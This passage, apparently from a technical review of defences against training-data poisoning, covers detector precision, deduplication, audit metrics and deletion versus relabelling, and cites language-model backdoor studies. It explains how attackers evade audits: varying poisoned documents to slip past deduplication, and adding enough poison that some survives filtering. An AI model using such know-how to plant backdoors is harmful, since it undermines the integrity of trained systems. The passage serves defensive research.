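The attack in Phantom Transfer depends instead on the share of training data that is poisoned. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text doesn't contain an attacker's trigger, so training on it doesn't weaken the model's response to that trigger, whereas every clean example that expresses a different preference counteracts an attempt to change the model's general preferences.

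Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poison. The experiments measure how much poison it takes to backdoor a model, but they don't test how much would get through a real cleaning process, where a filter might well notice hundreds of random tokens.

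### Finding one document in a million

If the number of poisons stays the same while the dataset grows, each poisoned document becomes harder to find. Let $\pi$ be the share of poisoned examples, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In a dataset of a billion examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 990 poisoned examples and flag about ten million clean ones. Roughly one flagged example in 10,000 would be poisoned. The same detector would have 99% precision on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples.

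The one-in-a-million share is realistic. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on about 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, so 250 documents are about one in a million.

People couldn't review all ten million flagged examples, because at one minute each that would take more than 80 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Measuring a rate that low requires millions of examples already known to be clean.

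A second detector could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag about 980 poisons and 100,000 clean examples. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because several detectors may flag a clean page in a rare language or an odd format for the same reason. Such pages would make up much of the remaining list.

### The cost of finding neighbours

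Finding the neighbours among a billion examples takes a lot of computation. Comparing every example with every other takes about $10^{18}$ comparisons, or half that if each pair is compared only once. If each example has 768 features, the full $10^{18}$ comparisons take about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. A processor that performed $10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need about 180 days. Many processors could share this work, but a dataset ten times larger would need a hundred times as much computation. Storing the features alone would take about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per number.

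*Approximate* nearest-neighbour search avoids most of the comparisons but misses some neighbours. A common method divides the examples into groups in advance and searches only the groups closest to the example being checked. With 100,000 groups of 10,000 examples each, comparing an example with every group's centre and then with every member of the nearest ten groups takes 200,000 comparisons instead of a billion.

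Missing one of twenty neighbours hardly changes a vote. Missing neighbours matter more in a density test, because an example whose true neighbours fall into unsearched groups looks more isolated than it is. The approximate method may therefore produce extra false alarms for examples near the edges of groups. When poison is this rare, even a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds far more false alarms than there are true detections.

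The random batches used by Huang and colleagues require even less computation, since each example is compared with only 2,047 others. Their detector processed CC3M in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or about one processor-hour. At that rate, a billion pairs would take around 430 processor-hours. But the detector first needs a model trained on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours for CC3M. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a billion pairs would take over 40,000 processor-hours.

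Random batches don't work for agreement tests. A photograph of one kind of deer may have hundreds of close matches among a billion images but probably none among 2,047 chosen at random, so the test would compare its caption with unrelated ones. LEMoN avoids this by searching a full reference set, which is practical for the 369,000 chest X-rays but takes much more computation for a web scrape.

In one larger test, Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the 2.9 million CC3M pairs still available to them, kept the million pairs that LEMoN ranked cleanest, and trained a new model on those. The new model was slightly more accurate than one trained on a million pairs chosen by CLIP similarity, but less accurate than one trained on the whole dataset. Removing almost two thirds of the data apparently hurt accuracy more than the cleaner captions helped.

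### Removing duplicates

Many dataset builders delete duplicates before training. This reduces the number of searches and stops exact copies from outvoting the other neighbours in an agreement test. Keeping only one of the 798 birthday cake images in CC3M would probably have prevented the dataset's accidental backdoor.

An attacker can get past deduplication by varying the poisoned examples. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues begin with different ordinary text and end with different random tokens. They share only the trigger phrase, so a search for exact copies would find none of them, and a search for near-copies would probably find few. An ordinary image comparison would likewise miss patched photographs of different scenes.

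Removing clean duplicates can increase the share of documents that are poisoned. If 40% of a billion documents are copies and the 1,000 poisoned ones are all different, deduplication raises the poisoned share from one in a million to one in 600,000. This hardly affects an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. It makes detection slightly easier, because at the same 1% false-alarm rate the detector would flag about six million clean documents instead of ten million.

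## Whether deleting flagged examples makes the model safer

The fifth premise is that deleting the flagged examples makes the trained model safer. Detection scores don't measure this, so testing it requires deleting the examples an audit flags, training a new model on the rest and then attacking that model. Dey and Islam did this for five audits of FLIP's flipped labels. They deleted the same number of images for each audit, so the training sets differed only in which images were missing.

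### Equal deletions, different models

All five audits used features from the small DINOv2 model. The similarity margin is a finer version of the neighbour vote. It is an example's average similarity to the neighbours with the strongest rival label minus its average similarity to the neighbours that share its label. The trimmed prototype score is the one tested earlier, and the plain version keeps outliers in the class averages. Each audit deleted 2,728 images in the dog-to-cat case and 2,981 in the truck-to-deer case.

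| | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer | Attack success, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Similarity margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% | 0.630 | 11.4% |
| Plain prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 0.968 | 0.4% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |

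On dog to cat, the audit with the highest AUROC was one of the worst at reducing attack success. The two prototype scores had the lowest AUROC but left less than half the attack success of any other method. On car to truck, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype score (0.961 against 0.959) but again left more than twice as much attack success.

AUPRC is a better guide, since it ranks the prototype scores well ahead on both pairs. Dey and Islam point out that it can still mislead, because the similarity margin beat the neighbour vote on both detection measures but produced a worse model both times. However, the gaps between the models were only about three percentage points, and the results have no error bars. When Dey and Islam trained three models on dog to cat after deleting the examples that the trimmed prototype flagged, the standard deviation was 2.5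 points.

The truck-to-deer column has stronger evidence for their view. The neighbour vote and Confident Learning have similar AUPRCs, 0.614 and 0.584, but the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time after the neighbour vote and 51.3% after Confident Learning. AUPRC averages over every possible cut-off, whereas the model depends on which examples score above the one cut-off the audit uses.

### Why AUROC misleads

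Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 labels are flipped and an audit deletes the 2,728 most suspicious images. Audit A ranks 2,728 correctly labelled images first and all 1,500 flips immediately after them. It deletes no flips, but its AUROC is still 0.944 (45,772/48,500) because each flip ranks above the other 45,772 correctly labelled images.

Audit B puts 88% of the flips at the very top of its ranking and scatters the rest at random. Its AUROC is $0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.5 = 0.94$, slightly lower than A's, but it deletes over 1,320 flips. AUROC counts every good image that a flip outranks, including tens of thousands that the audit would never delete.

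Recall at the intended number of deletions is more informative. Deleting the examples flagged by the neighbour vote left about 485 flipped labels in the dog-to-cat training data but only 130 in the truck-to-deer data.

### Choosing settings by their effect on the model

Dey and Islam trained 20 models on the truck-to-deer attack to see how the number of neighbours, $k$, affects the result. The neighbour vote's AUPRC peaked at $k = 200$, but $k = 500$ gave a slightly better model. Its accuracy was 92.36%, compared with 92.27% at $k = 200$, and the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time instead of 0.7%.

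This is weak evidence that the best $k$ for detection differs from the best $k$ for the model. The gap in attack success is four test images out of 1,000, and accuracy varies by more than 0.09 points between repeated training runs. The audit also deleted every image that scored above 0.5, and a larger $k$ led to more deletions, so a fairer test would hold the number of deletions fixed.

In practice an auditor can't choose $k$ by attack success, because measuring it requires knowing the trigger and the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images is easy to measure but reveals little about a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in models trained on small images of digits and clothes succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer models had similar accuracies,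 92.0% after the neighbour vote and 91.5% after Confident Learning, even though one was six times as vulnerable as the other.

Even when label errors are accidental, tuning a detector's settings by the retrained model's performance requires trustworthy labels. George and colleagues used held-out examples to tune the share of data to delete. Deletion usually improved the model when those examples were correctly labelled, but when they contained the same kinds of error as the training data, the tuned share was mostly zero. Across their text and tabular datasets, a detector's AUROC was only mildly correlated with the quality of the retrained model, perhaps because detectors with similar scores can discard very different good examples.

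An auditor can test the audits by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the data, running each audit on that copy and attacking the models retrained afterwards. The test only measures protection against attacks that the auditor has thought of.

### Whether removal saturates

Dey and Islam conclude that removal *saturates*, meaning that past some point, catching more poison no longer makes the attack less successful. Their main evidence is the earlier result on flips aimed at the prototype score. The neighbour vote caught many more of these flips than the prototype score did, yet the retrained models were about equally vulnerable. However, both audits left more than half of the flips in place, and the attack was already weak before any deletion, so the experiment can't show what happens when an audit catches nearly all the flips.

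Across different pairs of classes, the trimmed prototype's AUPRC ranged from 0.727 (dog to cat) to 0.789 (car to truck), while attack success after deletion stayed near 24%. But each pair is a separate attack, and a clean model confuses some pairs more than others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catching more poison.

If attack success plotted against the number of flipped labels is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, that might explain the results better than a limit on how much deletion can help. FLIP works almost as well with its best 1,000 flipped labels as with 1,500. Deleting the least useful 500 would therefore seem to achieve nothing, even though it would bring the attack closer to the point where further deletions weaken it.

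### How much poison has to survive

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested a filter near the lower end of that curve. They poisoned 5,407 of about 85,500 one-second recordings by adding a quiet clap to recordings of various words and relabelling them "left". The filter is a neighbour vote that uses clusters as the neighbourhoods. It trains an encoder on the recordings without labels, groups the resulting representations into 1,000 clusters, and keeps only the recordings that carry the most common label in their cluster.

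| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Poison left (approx.) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5,407 | 99.8% |
| Random deletion | 29.8% | 30.0% | 3,800 | 99.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 1,610 | 99.5% |
| Cluster vote | 99.6% | 7.4% | 23 | 1.7% |

Removing 70% of the poisoned recordings made the model almost no safer. In tests that left a chosen number of them in the data, a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply, while accuracy stayed around 95%. A refined version of the cluster vote removed 98.6% of the poisoned recordings from an attack that used music as the trigger, but about 75 remained and the attack still succeeded 21% of the time.

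When the clap was louder, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The encoder had probably learned to group recordings by the clap, so most of a poisoned recording's neighbours would have been poisoned too, with the same label.

Results for image–caption data are similar. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines several signs of poisoning, including captions that don't fit those of similar images and phrases that recur unusually often. Its filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 attacks. After filtering, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, though one of those 13 had barely worked before.

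The filter removed 91% of the poison from one attack, ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that the filter had caught left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%, so the missed 9% was enough to keep the attack working.

Deletion that leaves some poison behind may sometimes even help the attacker. After a version of *TraceGuard* deleted a fixed 5% of the data, a backdoor triggered by a phrase succeeded 59% of the time, up from 31% with no deletion. The deletion might have removed clean examples that counteracted the poison, but each figure comes from a single training run.

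High recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much poison the attacker added. *SCR* detects at least 98% of poisoned examples in every setting tested, which would leave up to 100 out of 5,000 poisoned examples in the data. If an attack needs $m$ poisoned examples to survive an audit with recall $r$, the attacker has to add about $m/(1-r)$. For 50 survivors and 98% recall, that is 2,500 examples, fifty times as many as without the audit. This could stop an attacker who can add a few hundred examples but not one who can add thousands. The calculation also assumes that recall stays fixed, which is optimistic for a neighbour vote because additional poison can outvote the correct labels.

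*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) examines the highest poisoning rate at which a detector still catches enough poison to make the attack harmless. This is more useful to know than how much poison the detector catches on average.

An auditor also has to consider how much data a method deletes when there is no attack. *SCR* deleted nothing from three clean datasets. *TraceGuard* deleted 5–10% of clean single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture of them.

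### Deletion and its alternatives

Deletion can reduce accuracy even when many of the labels are wrong. Srikanth and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from doctors' reports. When they trained on 5% of the dataset, deleting suspected errors raised the AUROC for an enlarged heart by 3.3 points but lowered it for fluid in the lungs by 0.5. The gains shrank as they used more of the dataset, and deletion worsened detection of one condition at every size from 25% upwards. Each X-ray had several labels, and discarding only the doubtful labels worked better than discarding the whole image.

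When a label is visibly wrong, the safest alternative to deleting the example is to have a person check it. George and colleagues corrected the least trusted 10% of labels in each dataset, and on most datasets this improved the model more than correcting a random 10%. At ten seconds per image, checking the 2,728 images flagged in the dog-to-cat case would take about seven and a half hours and would return roughly 1,700 good images to the training set. Review does not remove poison that the audit missed, and a reviewer may approve a poisoned image whose label looks right.

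Relabelling an example with its neighbours' most common label takes no human work, and it corrects a mislabelled truck image that lies among correctly labelled ones. If the image also contains a trigger, the new label may even weaken the backdoor, because the model then trains on an image that has the trigger but is labelled "truck" instead of "deer".

But relabelling does more harm than deletion when the neighbours' label is wrong for the flagged point. In the earlier example of 20 clean points and 30 poisoned ones, deletion removes the clean points and leaves 30 wrong labels, while relabelling gives the clean points the attacker's label and leaves 50. It would also relabel correctly labelled deer of a rare breed as horses.

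Giving suspicious examples less weight avoids a sharp cut-off. The auditor could multiply each example's contribution to the training loss by $1 - d(i)$, where $d(i)$ is the disagreement score. A truck image with a flipped label that differs from the labels of 18 of its 20 neighbours would keep 10% of its weight, and a rare deer image whose label differs from those of six of its ten neighbours would keep 40%.

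However, 1,500 flipped labels at a tenth of their weight still affect the model about as much as 150 at full weight. A large network may also fit them if it trains for long enough. George and colleagues describe more elaborate methods that use a trusted set to reweight or relabel each example, and warn that an error in the trusted set can badly damage the result.

The last option is to discard the label and train on the input as an unlabelled example. The table compares the likely effects of four of these options. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, not experimental results.

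| Flagged example | Delete | Human review | Neighbours' label | Keep without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with a flipped label | Removes the harm | Corrects the label | Corrects the label | Model probably guesses "truck" |
| Truck with a trigger, labelled "deer" | Removes the harm | Corrects the label, may miss the trigger | Corrects the label, may weaken the backdoor | Depends on whether the model has learned the trigger |
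| Rare deer among horses | Loses a good example | Keeps it | Adds a wrong label | Model may guess "horse" |
| Honest cat outvoted by planted "dogs" | Loses a good example | Keeps it | Adds the attacker's label | Model may guess "dog" |

Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They suggest next trying relabelling, lower weights and training methods that tolerate some poison against FLIP. They also cite an earlier defence by Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu that uses a neighbourhood test to clean up flipped labels.

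### Keeping the input and discarding the label

In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) developed this option for accidental errors. Their method uses each example's training loss to divide the data into a probably clean part, which keeps its labels, and a doubtful part, which loses them. It then trains a model on both parts with an improved version of MixMatch, one of the semi-supervised methods that Carlini attacked. An auditor could divide the data by neighbour vote instead of training loss.

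A model that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, which is called *confirmation bias*. DivideMix trains two networks and gives each one the other's division of the data, so that neither relies only on its own output. According to *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), later work on a method called Robust LR still found confirmation bias in DivideMix and tried to reduce it by estimating how reliable each prediction was.

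George and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep the inputs because their study assumes that only the labels are wrong. This assumption holds for FLIP, whose images are all genuine, so removing a flipped label from a photograph of a truck leaves an ordinary unlabelled photograph.

Discarding only the label assumes that the image is harmless, which is false if the attacker has also altered the image or chosen it for its position in the data. A semi-supervised learner still trains on the unlabelled image, and both Carlini and Shejwalkar and colleagues showed how to attack such learners through unlabelled data. If the audit flags a real deer that carries a trigger, the learner will probably guess "deer" and restore the clean-label backdoor. If it flags blended images that form a bridge, they join the unlabelled data, where the bridge can still work.

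An attacker who expected the audit to discard suspicious labels but keep the images could give the blended images absurd labels. The audit would then move those images into the unlabelled data, as the attacker intended. The earlier attacks placed their images directly in an unlabelled dataset, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested an attack that goes through a label audit. Until someone does, deleting a suspicious input that an attacker could have supplied is safer than keeping it without its label.
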